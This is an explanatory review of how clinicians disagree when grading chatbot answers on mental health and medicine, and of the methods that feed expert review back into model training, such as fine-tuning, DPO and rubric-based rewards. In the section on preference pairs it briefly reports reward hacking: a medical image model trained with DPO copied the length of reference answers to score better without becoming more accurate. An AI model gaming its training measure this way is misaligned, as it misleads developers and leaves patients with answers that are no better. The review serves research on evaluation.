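Jafari and colleagues sent 90 invented messages about mental health problems to each of four language models. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the writer described it. In one message about drinking, the writer's wife is asking about alcoholism, while another mentions only an elaborate after-work routine and bad mornings.

Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales and practising on examples together. Each then graded all 360 answers alone, without knowing which model had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors: severity of harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical next steps, and boundaries (how clearly the answer explained the chatbot's limits and when to seek professional help).

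The reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and values below 0.40 count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed about every topic, but most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations, with a mean absolute deviation of 0.602, followed by suicide (0.598) and self-harm (0.566). They disagreed least about ADHD (0.461). For example, scores of 4, 4 and 5 have a deviation of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 have one of 0.67. The gap between suicide and ADHD probably isn't due to chance, but it is small.

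In interviews after the grading, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it could not. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure if it made the person close the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't know, and so wanted the chatbot to state its limits clearly.

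All three outlooks are reasonable, but each belongs to one person, who described it after scoring the answers. None of the psychiatrists graded the same answer twice. The study therefore can't show whether they disagreed because of their outlooks, their habits in using the scale, or inconsistency.

### Which way the harm scales run

The study describes its harm scales in two opposite ways. In the main results, higher scores mean more potential harm. C gave the highest scores, averaging 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, and Jafari and colleagues conclude that C considered the answers more harmful and less helpful than the others did. But in the appendix, a severity score of 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely, and a 5 means no foreseeable harm. In the methods section, too, 1 is the worst score and 5 the best on every factor.

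High scores on the harm factors almost certainly meant less harm, as the appendix says, because the psychiatrists had its descriptions on screen while they graded. Their averages on those factors were all at least 3.9. If high scores had meant more harm, all three would have thought that a typical answer could do serious damage, yet they rated the same answers as mostly correct.

| Average score (5 is best) | A | B | C |
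|---|---|---|---|
| Six quality factors | 4.14 | 3.70 | 3.27 |
| Two harm factors | 4.33 | 3.95 | 4.76 |
| Boundaries alone | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |

C therefore found the answers the least helpful but also the least harmful, while B found them the most harmful. A developer who wanted a cautious reviewer for a crisis line might choose C based on the outlook described in the main text, but this psychiatrist gave the mildest harm ratings. A's "safety-first" outlook didn't predict the harm scores either, since A's were in the middle.

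### An argument about disclaimers

The interviews do explain the disagreement over boundaries. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%), and said that a high grade required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A gave a 4, but that is only slightly above C's rate for all answers, so it does not show that the two graded in opposite directions.

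Jafari and colleagues consider this a conflict of values that better measurement cannot resolve, but the wording of the scale probably contributed too. The scale defines a 2 as an answer with no disclaimer that oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as one that states the chatbot's role clearly and recommends professional care where needed. An answer that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither. Reviewer C seems to have based the grade on the missing disclaimer, and reviewer A on the referral.

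Two yes-or-no questions might have prevented most of this disagreement: does the answer say it comes from an AI, and does it recommend professional care? A and C would probably have agreed on both. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but the developer could then have settled that once, as policy, instead of being left with hundreds of contradictory scores.

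### The judgements of 186 physicians

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Satya Borgohain and Roy Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. In each one, a physician decided whether an answer met a particular criterion. There were 34 criteria, and the study calls each combination of question, answer and criterion a case. It divides the variation in grades into three parts:

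| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 2.4% |
| Which criterion they applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else, including the particular case | 81.8% |

The 2.4% means that physicians were about equally strict on average, so replacing the strictest and most lenient reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the grades of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. They also found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, although they had to guess each physician's specialty from the questions that person had graded.

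The 81.8% that the study treats as noise in the physicians' judgement must also include real differences between answers, since some clearly meet a criterion and others clearly don't. The kappa calculated earlier for these grades, roughly 0.36, implies that disagreement makes up about 64% of all the variation. Subtracting the physicians' 2.4% leaves about 61 points of disagreement tied to particular cases. The other 21 points or so of the 81.8% would be differences between answers that the physicians agreed on.

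Two physicians may disagree over a case because they consistently see it differently, or because either of them might have decided otherwise on another day. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show which is more common.

Physicians had separately labelled some of the questions according to the kind of uncertainty they involved. This allowed Borgohain and Mariathas to compare 8,526 cases:

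| Type of question | Cases with disagreement | Odds of disagreement, relative to no uncertainty (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Physicians can agree that an answer should state that the evidence is unclear. But they may disagree when facts about the patient are missing, because each physician has to imagine the patient. As Psychiatrist B said in the smaller study, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

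The finding about missing context is the most useful one here because developers can act on it, but missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. If adding the missing facts reduced disagreement on those questions to 13.2%, disagreement across all 8,526 cases would fall from about 19% to 13%. The actual drop may be smaller, because questions that lack context may also differ from the others in other ways, such as having criteria that are harder to apply.

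### Do the studies conflict?

They conflict less than the headline figures suggest. The 2.4% measures only how strict a physician is on average, and a reviewer who is strict about disclaimers and lenient about harm, as C was, can have a fairly ordinary average. Borgohain and Mariathas also ran a calculation that allowed each physician to be stricter on some criteria than on others. These differences accounted for about half of the 15.8% that had been attributed to the criteria. Roughly 8% of the variation may therefore come from the kind of personal standard that Jafari and colleagues describe, which is still modest but more than three times the original 2.4%.

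Panel size explains some of the remaining difference, since one unusual grader affects the results far more on a panel of three than on a panel of 186. Jafari and colleagues showed that psychiatrists can differ this much, but three graders were too few to measure how often that happens.

The form of the question probably also affects how much reviewers disagree. On a five-point scale for empathy, a strict reviewer can score every answer lower than a lenient one would, but the two will often give the same judgment on a yes-or-no criterion.

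Psychiatry itself is a weaker explanation for the disagreement, because mental health clinicians agree well when they grade specific behaviour. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians used a form with 30 narrowly defined items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. However, they all worked for one company and received training beforehand and feedback during the study, which may have made them grade more alike than clinicians in general would.

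Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, tested both kinds of judgement on the same conversations, which involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and drug use. Their six clinicians agreed 89.4% of the time on items about what the chatbot did, but only 65.7% of the time when rating the severity of the suicide risk on an ordered scale. The severity scale offered more options, and chatbots passed some of the behaviour items almost every time, so the clinicians' skill at the two tasks differs less than these percentages suggest.

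Doctors outside psychiatry also grade by different standards. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists independently labelled 50 cancer cases using the study's definitions. One matched the study's labels on all 50 and the other on 34. Of the 16 mismatches, 15 concerned whether there was enough information to decide or whether a treatment was the best choice. The second oncologist may have followed preferred clinical practice instead of the written definitions.

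The two main studies are therefore compatible. Broad scales allow reviewers' personal outlooks to influence their grades. Narrow criteria reduce that influence, but reviewers still disagree about many individual cases. To test this directly, the same psychiatrists could grade the same answers using both broad scales and narrow criteria.

### A two-to-one split

Suppose two general practitioners and a psychiatrist grade the warm and plain replies to the invented woman who takes sertraline. The general practitioners think her remark about the baby means she is exhausted, and they find the plain reply abrupt. The psychiatrist thinks she may be suicidal, and the warm reply includes no question about suicide.

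| Reviewer | Warm reply | Plain reply | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General practitioner | 4 | 3 | Warm |
| General practitioner | 4 | 3 | Warm |
| Psychiatrist | 1 | 5 | Plain |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.7 | Plain |

The warm reply wins under a majority vote and the plain one wins under averaging, so the developer's choice of method would determine what the model learns from the same reviewers' opinions.

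A majority vote would add a preference pair to the training data with the warm reply marked as better, and leave out the psychiatrist's objection. Voting takes little effort and works well when the dissenting reviewer has made a mistake, but it works badly when only that reviewer has noticed a danger. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, all three clinicians agreed on 336 of 450 ratings and split two to one on 113, so the majority overruled one clinician on about a quarter of the ratings. The most common disagreement between two clinicians was "best practice" versus "high potential for harm".

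Averaging reflects how strongly the reviewers feel. Here, the psychiatrist's 1 outweighs two mild preferences, which produces the safer result. But averaging also gives more influence to reviewers who use the ends of the scale. If the psychiatrist had given the warm reply a 3, the two replies would have tied at 3.7.

On the boundaries scale, averaging a 4 from psychiatrist A and a 2 from psychiatrist C would give a 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer, though neither psychiatrist had seen one. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) reports a similar effect when several language models graded replies to people in a mental health crisis. Combining the models' scores tended to pull ratings towards the middle and did no better than using the best single grader.

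### Discussion and a senior adjudicator

Reviewers can also discuss their disagreements and agree on a score. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters independently scored 4,134 answers. If their scores on any quality differed by two points or more, they reread the scenario, exchanged scores and written reasons, and agreed on a final score, which could differ from both original scores. They then recorded the reason for the final score. They did not discuss one-point differences, but checked them for a consistent bias.

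Both replies to the invented patient would qualify for discussion under that rule. If the general practitioners had skimmed over her remark, the psychiatrist could point it out, and all three might then prefer the plain reply. They could also agree on a kinder version of it. The training data would then contain an answer that all three approve of, which neither voting nor averaging can produce.

Discussion is less useful when reviewers have all seen the same facts and still disagree. Jafari and colleagues warn that reviewers may then reach a false consensus, where one gives up a defensible view to settle the matter. A senior or more confident colleague may prevail for reasons unrelated to the patient. Keeping the original grades beside the agreed one at least lets the developer see how often the same person gives way. But the warning goes too far if it discourages all discussion, because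 reviewers can't know whether they disagree about values until they have checked that nobody overlooked something.

A senior adjudicator can settle a disagreement without either reviewer changing their mind. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist settled disagreements about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. The haematologist saw both reviewers' answers side by side, with their comments and selected evidence, and could consult the same records. If the haematologist also abstained, the researchers dropped the item. In some cases, the reviewers had given the same answer in different words.

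That arrangement suits questions that the record can answer. For the invented patient, the result would depend on whom the developer appointed. A specialist in mental illness after childbirth would almost certainly choose the plain reply, and a third general practitioner might choose the warm one. Either choice would make the training data more consistent, but the data would follow one person's standard on the questions that divide experts. Nearly every answer would get a 2 for boundaries if C adjudicated those scores, while most would get a 3 or more if A did.

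The choice of grader also affects how safe a model appears. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians judged 31 answers that four AI graders had all considered appropriate. One clinician agreed with the AI graders on about 84% of the answers, and the other on about 74%.

### Dropping the question or adding facts

Some developers leave contested items out. The published version of HelpSteer2, a collection of general questions and answers for training chatbots, excludes those on which reviewers disagreed strongly. This makes the dataset cleaner, but it removes some topics more than others. In the psychiatrists' study, the same rule would exclude answers about psychosis, suicide and self-harm most often. The remaining training data may still include messages that openly mention suicide, because reviewers agree on those more easily, but it will include fewer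 indirect remarks like the one in the invented woman's message.

The benefit is also uncertain. *RA-DPO* (2026) selected preference pairs for a system that detects sexist comments, partly by how well reviewers agreed. The selected sets rarely gave better results than random sets of the same size. Dropping contested items makes more sense in a test, where a model should not lose points for choosing one of two defensible answers. Even then, developers should report how many they removed and on which topics.

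Reviewers can disagree because a question leaves out relevant facts, and adding those facts can help. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) took vague general questions, such as whether coffee is good for you, and added follow-up questions and answers about the person asking. Agreement between evaluators rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and in some comparisons they favored a different model.

If the developer gives only the reviewers an extra fact about an invented patient, such as a history of depression, training will reward the model for guessing something it couldn't know. If the model sees the fact too, it can learn how to use it. But patients often leave out important facts, and a model trained only on complete questions may not learn to ask for them.

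The most important missing fact about this woman is whether she is thinking of ending her life. Adding it to her message would probably bring the reviewers into agreement, but it would also remove the reason to ask her, which a good answer has to do. The developer should leave the message as it is and add a criterion on whether the reply asks. Facts such as whether she is breastfeeding are safer to add, since they would help reviewers judge the drug advice without revealing whether she is suicidal.

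### Keeping every grade

A developer can also store each reviewer's grade and train on the disagreement. The simplest way is to use a soft label, which records the share of reviewers who chose each option. The two-to-one split becomes 67% for the warm reply and 33% for the plain one. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where people regularly disagree, these shares describe opinion better than any one person's vote. But with three reviewers the shares are rough, because one changed vote would turn 67% into 33% or 100%.

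A reward model can use the shares directly. Let q be the share of reviewers who prefer the warm reply and p the model's predicted probability that a reviewer will prefer it. Training tries to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −[q × log p + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)]

After a majority vote, q is 1, and the loss keeps shrinking as p approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards complete confidence in the warm reply. With the soft label, q is 0.67, and the loss is smallest when p is also 0.67, so raising p further increases the loss. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how to use soft labels when training on preference pairs without a reward model. It also notes that the usual method treats a yes-or-no label as the truth.

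*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a reward model can learn where people disagree. The researchers used two collections of general questions, with two answers to each question that several people had compared or scored. Reviewers' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and on 24% in HelpSteer2, after the researchers restored items that had been excluded from HelpSteer2. Errors in the answers were only a minor cause. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague question.

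The researchers first trained standard reward models, which give each answer a single score. These models favoured one answer about as strongly when people had disagreed as when they had agreed. Training on every vote instead of the majority vote did not solve the problem, because a single score cannot distinguish a mediocre answer from one that people either love or hate.

They then trained a model to predict each answer's average score and how widely people's scores would vary. On 500 new pairs from MultiPref, it identified the preferred answer as accurately as the standard model (66.4% against 66.3%). It was better at telling divisive pairs from those on which people agreed, scoring 0.615 against the standard model's 0.458 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On HelpSteer2, the best version scored 0.648 on the same measure but was slightly less accurate than the standard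 model at identifying the preferred answer.

The experiment shows that keeping disagreement need not make a reward model less accurate, but with a score of 0.615, the model's predictions of disagreement are too weak to replace a second human reviewer. Zhang and colleagues also did not use the reward model to train a chatbot. Disagreement may be even harder to predict in medicine, where Borgohain and Mariathas reached only 0.58 on the same kind of measure using features such as answer length.

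Other experiments give mixed results, mostly outside medicine:

- *Who Said What* (2017) trained a system on photographs of the eye to predict each doctor's diagnosis separately instead of one combined diagnosis, and reports that this improved classification.
- *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) used soft labels to find political arguments that leave something unstated. The system found 70.6% of the most disputed kind, compared with 60.8% after training on majority labels, but the two versions also differed in their training objective.
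- *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) trained models to detect sexism in Arabic comments. Soft labels and individual reviewers' labels changed which comments the models and reviewers agreed on more than they improved agreement overall.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gives a practical reason to keep trying. Researchers put each difficult clinical decision to language models ten times, and the models usually made the same choice every time, even on cases that divided physicians. A patient who consulted one of these models would have no hint that another doctor might advise something else.

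But a soft label would not have protected the invented woman, because the model would still be trained to prefer the warm reply, with the psychiatrist's objection recorded as a 33% minority view. Storing reviewers' reasons with their grades would help, since the developer could then see that the objection was about suicide rather than style. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking reviewers to state their outlook before they begin, and treating strong disagreement as a reason for further human review.

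A developer could turn this into a rule that no answer enters the training data while any reviewer objects that it is unsafe. The three reviewers would then have to discuss the warm reply before it could be used, whatever the vote. The rule should cover only safety objections, because otherwise a reviewer with C's standards could delay 92% of the answers over a missing disclaimer.

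## How do approved answers get back into the model, and does it help?

Models usually score better after training on expert-reviewed data, but few experiments show how much of the gain comes from the review. Most compare a model before and after training, so the measured gain includes whatever the model would have learned from the same data without review. In the clearest comparison, physicians edited grading criteria that a language model had drafted. Their edits improved results on most tests but lowered one safety score.

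Developers use five main methods to train a model on expert reviews, and each conveys a different part of the expert's judgment. Suppose a psychiatrist reads the draft reply to the invented woman who takes sertraline and decides that the drug advice is right, but that the cheerful last line must go and the reply must ask about suicide.

| Route | What the model gets | What it doesn't get |
|---|---|---|
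| Fine-tuning on approved answers | Other answers that the psychiatrist accepted | This draft, and what was wrong with it |
| Correcting, then fine-tuning | The corrected reply | Which lines the psychiatrist changed |
| Preference pair | Both versions, and which is better | Why it is better, and by how much |
| Reward for meeting criteria | The psychiatrist's reasons, written as criteria | Anything that has no criterion |
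| Examples in the prompt | A few approved replies to read before answering | Every review that doesn't fit in the prompt |

### Fine-tuning on approved answers

The developer pairs each approved answer with its question and has the model predict the answer one word at a time. (Models really work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

loss = −[log p(first word) + log p(second word) + … + log p(last word)]

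Each p is the probability the model assigns to the next word of the approved answer, given the question and the preceding words. A word with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11. Every word has the same weight, so a question about suicide in the answer counts no more per word than a greeting. An answer that barely passed review also counts as much as an excellent one.

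The largest loop of this kind produced SafeMed-R1, a Chinese medical model (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026). It started with 362,130 exam-style questions, each with an answer and a written explanation. Over two months, 160 physicians from 14 specialties checked the questions and answers, then scored each explanation from 0 to 2 on five qualities, such as medical accuracy and completeness. They revised or flagged the faulty ones. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, also tried each question up to five times. It failed every attempt on 6.4% of the questions, and at least two licensed clinicians reviewed each of these. If the clinicians could not agree on a question, the team rewrote or removed it.

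The team kept 311,088 items, each approved by at least two clinicians. The paper reports that 81% of items needed no changes, physicians revised 16%, and the team removed 3%, but the total fell by 14% from the starting number. Each physician gave at least 3,889 approvals on average, or about 65 a day without a day off, so many of the checks must have been quick. About 90% of the physicians were residents, who are still training in their specialty.

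Ding and colleagues fine-tuned the model Qwen3-32B on these items and on separate material about safety and ethics. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 questions designed to provoke unsafe answers.

| Test (score out of 100) | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 77.7 | 78.3 | 79.6 |
| MedSafety | 65.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
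| MedEthics | 64.7 | 80.0 | 80.7 |

Most of the physicians' work went into the exam-style items, yet fine-tuning raised the exam score by less than one point. The much larger gains in safety and ethics probably came from the separate material that an expert panel had annotated. That material covers nine areas of safety and eleven of ethics, the same numbers as the two tests, so it may partly have prepared the model for those tests. Three experts also compared SafeMed-R1 with junior doctors on 30 invented cases with a medication risk, and rated it about as correct as the doctors and better on medication safety.

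These results don't show how much the physicians' review helped, because Ding and colleagues did not train a version on the unreviewed items. The physicians left 81% of the items unchanged, so such a version might have scored almost as well. The records of scores and edits are still useful, because a developer can use them to trace a recurring problem in the model's answers to the training examples that caused it.

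Fine-tuning can also teach a model to do well only on the questions it has seen. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ClinAlign* using HealthBench. They had GPT-5.1 write three answers to each of 3,000 HealthBench questions after showing it the physicians' criteria and a clinician's ideal answer. A small model trained on those 9,000 answers improved from 41.3% to about 52% on the same questions, but its score on the other 2,000 fluctuated without lasting improvement. Physicians had not approved the 9,000 answers, so the experiment points to a risk in training models to copy answers but doesn't test expert review.

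### Correcting answers before training

Correcting answers lets a developer keep questions that the model answered badly, which are often the ones it most needs to learn from. The expert edits the draft or sends it back with comments, someone checks the new version, and training then proceeds as before.

Answers written by doctors may need correction too. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* used about 100,000 questions and doctors' replies from an online consultation service. One person had pain and a swollen neck 36 hours after root canal treatment and asked whether it was safe to fly and go diving. The doctor saw no need to postpone the trip and recommended doses of an antibiotic and painkillers without asking about allergies. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol gave this reply the worst possible safety score and rated only 27.7% of all the replies as reasonably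 safe.

The same model then rewrote 45,000 replies to make them safer, and five clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the new versions. Each clinician took about 5,000, comparing the patient's question, the old reply and the new one. The researchers then randomly reassigned the replies for two more rounds, so each was reviewed three times. If a reply failed, GPT-5.6 Sol revised it using the clinician's comments, up to two or three times. If it still failed, the clinician rewrote it by hand. At the four minutes per answer assumed earlier, the 75,000 reviews would have taken each clinician 1,000 hours, so they probably worked much faster.

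The researchers combined the 25,000 replies with 20,000 that a program had selected from a separate pool. They mixed this safety set with 50,000 ordinary, unscreened replies, then varied how often training drew on the safety set. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models they trained. GPT-4 judged the model's answers to 466 patient questions, and the safe rate is the share it judged safe.

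| Share of training from the safety set | Safe rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 19.9% |
| Half | 55.6% | 21.3% |
| All | 74.7% | 19.8% |

The safety set clearly made the model safer, and using it for half of the training didn't reduce medical quality. The other model, Qwen3-8B, followed the same pattern, and its safe rate rose from 69.7% to 86.3%. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the clinicians' review from the effect of GPT-5.6 Sol's rewriting. The researchers could have tested this by training one model on reviewed rewrites and another on the same number of unreviewed ones, since they had 20,000 rewrites that no clinician had checked.

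In the Bangla mental health dataset, the final check on some answers was a language model's score. When an answer needed revision based on Grok 4's score, trained annotators edited it under the psychologists' supervision, and Grok scored it again. Faria and colleagues kept a revised answer only if its new average was at least 4, so an edit that the psychologists supported could still be rejected. Grok's scores agreed fairly well with the psychologists' overall (ICC 0.71), but least well on self-destructive thoughts (0.57), where a wrong rejection or approval matters most. The final dataset has 437 answers from language models and 188 that the psychologists wrote themselves. Faria and colleagues did not train a model on it, so its value for training is unknown.

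### What an edit teaches

Doctors who use a model at work correct its drafts every day, which gives developers a large supply of edits at no extra cost. But a doctor may know things about a patient that the model does not. The invented woman's doctor, knowing that she once had an ulcer, might add "avoid ibuprofen because of your ulcer". Her message doesn't mention an ulcer, so a model trained on that correction could learn to invent one for other patients.

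*Actionable Feedback* calls an edit ungrounded when nothing in the model's input supports it. The researchers examined 30,000 visits in which a clinician had edited notes drafted by a commercial product, and estimated that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one ungrounded edit. They also separated global edits, which would improve the notes for any clinician, from personal edits, which reflect preferences such as bullet points or certain abbreviations.

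Because real edits of this kind are not public, the researchers simulated them for summaries of 5,821 hospital stays. Three small models drafted the summaries, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match what the patient's clinician had really written. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the edited summaries in three ways:

- With all the edits, the summaries matched the clinicians' versions more closely but contained more unsupported statements. On a five-point scale of accuracy, one model fell from 3.39 to 1.94.
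- Without the ungrounded edits, the models kept much of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy.
- Without the personal edits as well, two of the models became slightly better supported by the patient's records, but matched the clinicians' summaries less closely than when the personal edits stayed in.

Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten of the hospital stays and reached a similar conclusion. In eight of the ten, they thought the untrained model's summary was better supported than the one from the model trained on all edits. When the ungrounded edits were left out of training, they judged the trained model's summary at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine.

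The distinction between global and personal edits is much less reliable. The program that sorted them agreed with the nurse practitioners on only 13 of 25 edits, and the nurse practitioners all agreed with each other on only 16. A change from "some risk" to "a serious risk" could be one doctor's habit or a correction that every patient needs. Discarding every edit that looks personal could remove medical judgment, but the model would learn a mixture of styles if they were all kept. A developer could learn more by checking whether several clinicians make the same edit.

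### Turning a correction into a preference pair

A developer can also train on the preference pair that a correction supplies. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does this without a separate reward model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start and trains a second copy to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) ÷ p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) ÷ p₀(worse))])

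The formula has these parts:

- p(better) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole better answer, and p₀(better) is the frozen copy's probability for it. Their ratio is how much more likely training has made that answer.
- The second ratio is the same quantity for the worse answer. Subtracting its logarithm gives the margin by which training has moved the model towards the better answer.
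- β is a positive number that the developer chooses. With a larger β, a smaller change in the model is enough to reduce the loss, so the model stays closer to the frozen copy.
- σ is an S-shaped function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result is the predicted probability that a reviewer would choose the better answer.
- The negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is close to 1.

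At the start, the two copies are identical, so both ratios are 1, the margin is 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the psychiatrist's version 1,000 times as likely and the draft 1,000 times less likely. With β at 0.1, the predicted probability rises to 0.80 and the loss falls to 0.22. An 80-word answer becomes 1,000 times as likely if the probability of each word rises by only about 9%.

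The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the better and worse answers, so it can fall even if both become less likely, as long as the worse one's likelihood drops faster. A wider margin also doesn't guarantee better answers. *MedLLM* (2026) reports that DPO sharply widened the margin between correct and incorrect answers in a very small medical model but barely changed its accuracy.

A pair gives the most precise training signal when its two answers are nearly identical. If the psychiatrist changes only the last line of the draft, the text before it adds the same amount to both ratios and cancels out, so only the congratulations and the question about suicide affect the comparison. If the psychiatrist writes a new reply, the answers also differ in length, tone and layout, and training can't isolate the differences that mattered.

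*Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in models that describe medical images. When ready-made reference answers were used as the better answer in each pair, the model copied their length and got better at ranking the pairs, but its medical accuracy did not improve. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores higher on the training measure without improving at the skill being measured. The researchers then made new pairs by correcting only the wrong medical phrases in the model's own answers, and rewarded only those corrections. Average scores on the two models tested were 5.3 and 4.7 points higher than with ordinary DPO, though the method also included other changes, such as training on images with the evidence blurred.

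A preference pair reflects expert judgment only if an expert chose the better answer. Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, had a language model rewrite doctors' online replies in a more soothing tone, then marked the new version as better and the doctor's own reply as worse. Of the methods they tried, DPO got the highest scores for emotional support from another language model. But no clinician had confirmed that the soothing versions were better, and a doctor's reply that urged someone to get help might have been marked as worse.

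One expert choice can also yield several pairs. *MentalHospital* (2026) trains an automated grader of psychiatric consultations by having a clinician pick the best of five proposed ratings, each with written reasons. Every rating with the same score as the clinician's choice counts as better, and the rest count as worse. This makes good use of the clinician's time, but it also counts ratings with the right score and poor reasoning as better.

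### Rewarding a model for meeting criteria

Criteria let experts pass on their reasons as well as their verdicts. An automated grader checks the model's answers against the criteria, and the scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so no expert has to write a perfect reply. ClinAlign uses a version called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which compares each answer with a group of others to the same question. If eight replies to the invented woman averaged 40% on her rubric, one that scored 78% would become more likely and one that scored 26% less likely.

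Lyu and colleagues built their criteria from 7,034 real medical questions, each with two answers from language models. Three physicians chose the better answer to each question. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the questions, and the majority decided the rest. For each question, GPT-5.1 then drafted a set of 7 to 20 criteria that reflected the physicians' choice. One physician suggested changes, and a second checked the result. If they disagreed, the criteria went through another round. About three quarters of the sets needed only one round, and none needed more than three.

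The project took 111 physicians 632 hours at $24 an hour, for a total of $15,173, or about $2.16 and 5.4 minutes per question. If the total covers both the choices and the edits, each physician spent less than a minute on each step, compared with the four minutes that CQA-Eval's physicians took to grade one answer. The low cost is an advantage, but such brief checks could easily overlook a missing criterion.

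### Putting approved examples in the prompt

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put a few approved answers in the prompt, the text the model reads before it replies. The developer sends these examples, along with the instructions, with each new question. If experts withdraw their approval of an answer, the developer can delete it immediately, without retraining the model. But only a limited number of examples fit in the prompt, and the model stops imitating them as soon as they are removed.

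Faria and colleagues tested three models with and without examples that psychologists had written. With the examples, the average scores Grok gave for emotional sensitivity rose by 0.3 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and those for cultural appropriateness rose by 0.4 or 0.5. Clarity improved by no more than 0.2 because it was already high. Also telling the models to play a compassionate adviser and reflect before answering raised sensitivity by another 0.3 or 0.4 points. The comparison is useful because the models stayed the same, but it relies on Grok's scores.

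Psychiatrists were less impressed by another system that used approved examples. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (Hish, Nagendran and Compton, 2026) presents MIND, which answers questions about the antidepressant escitalopram. Its prompt contains provider-approved examples and relevant passages from patient information by seven organisations. MIND answered 38 of 50 questions and replied that it had no answer to the other 12. An automated grader ranked MIND above ChatGPT on all six rubric qualities, including accuracy and safety.

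Ten psychiatrists then compared the two sets of 38 answers without knowing which system had written them. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 57.6% of the time. They rated MIND's answers complete more often than ChatGPT's (70.3% against 56.3%) but accurate less often (71.6% against 78.9%), and saw no real difference in safety. MIND's answers were almost twice as long, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. The psychiatrists agreed only slightly with one another. The study also didn't test MIND without its examples, so the examples may have helped even though the psychiatrists preferred ChatGPT's answers overall.

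### Training with and without the experts' work

ClinAlign offers the best evidence on what experts add. Lyu and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the same 7,034 questions, one with criteria GPT-5.1 drafted and the other with the physicians' edited versions.

| Test | Before training | Drafted criteria | Edited criteria | Effect of the edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, all questions | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 | +4.1 |
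| HealthBench, hard questions | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 | +1.7 |
| Medical reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 | +6.9 |
| Medical language understanding | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.9 | +3.3 |
| Medical safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 | −3.6 |
| Difficult general questions | 15.0 | 34.9 | 39.7 | +4.8 |

Physicians' edits to the drafted criteria account for about 40% of the gain on HealthBench, but only about 10% of the gain on its hard questions. The rest came from criteria that no physician had corrected. On medical reasoning, the drafted criteria brought no improvement, and the whole gain came with the edits.

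The fall in the safety and ethics score conflicts with Lyu and colleagues' claim that the physicians' work made safety-critical behaviour, such as sending people to urgent care, more consistent. The edits may have shifted attention from general warnings to medical content. The results have no margins of error, so the fall, like the smaller gains, may also be due to chance.

The comparison also understates the physicians' contribution. GPT-5.1 drafted its criteria after seeing which answer the physicians had preferred, so both versions of the model benefited from their choices. A third version, with criteria based on ordinary users' preferences, would have shown how much the physicians' choices helped. Those choices probably made a difference, because individual physicians agreed with the users on only 60% to 64% of the pairs.

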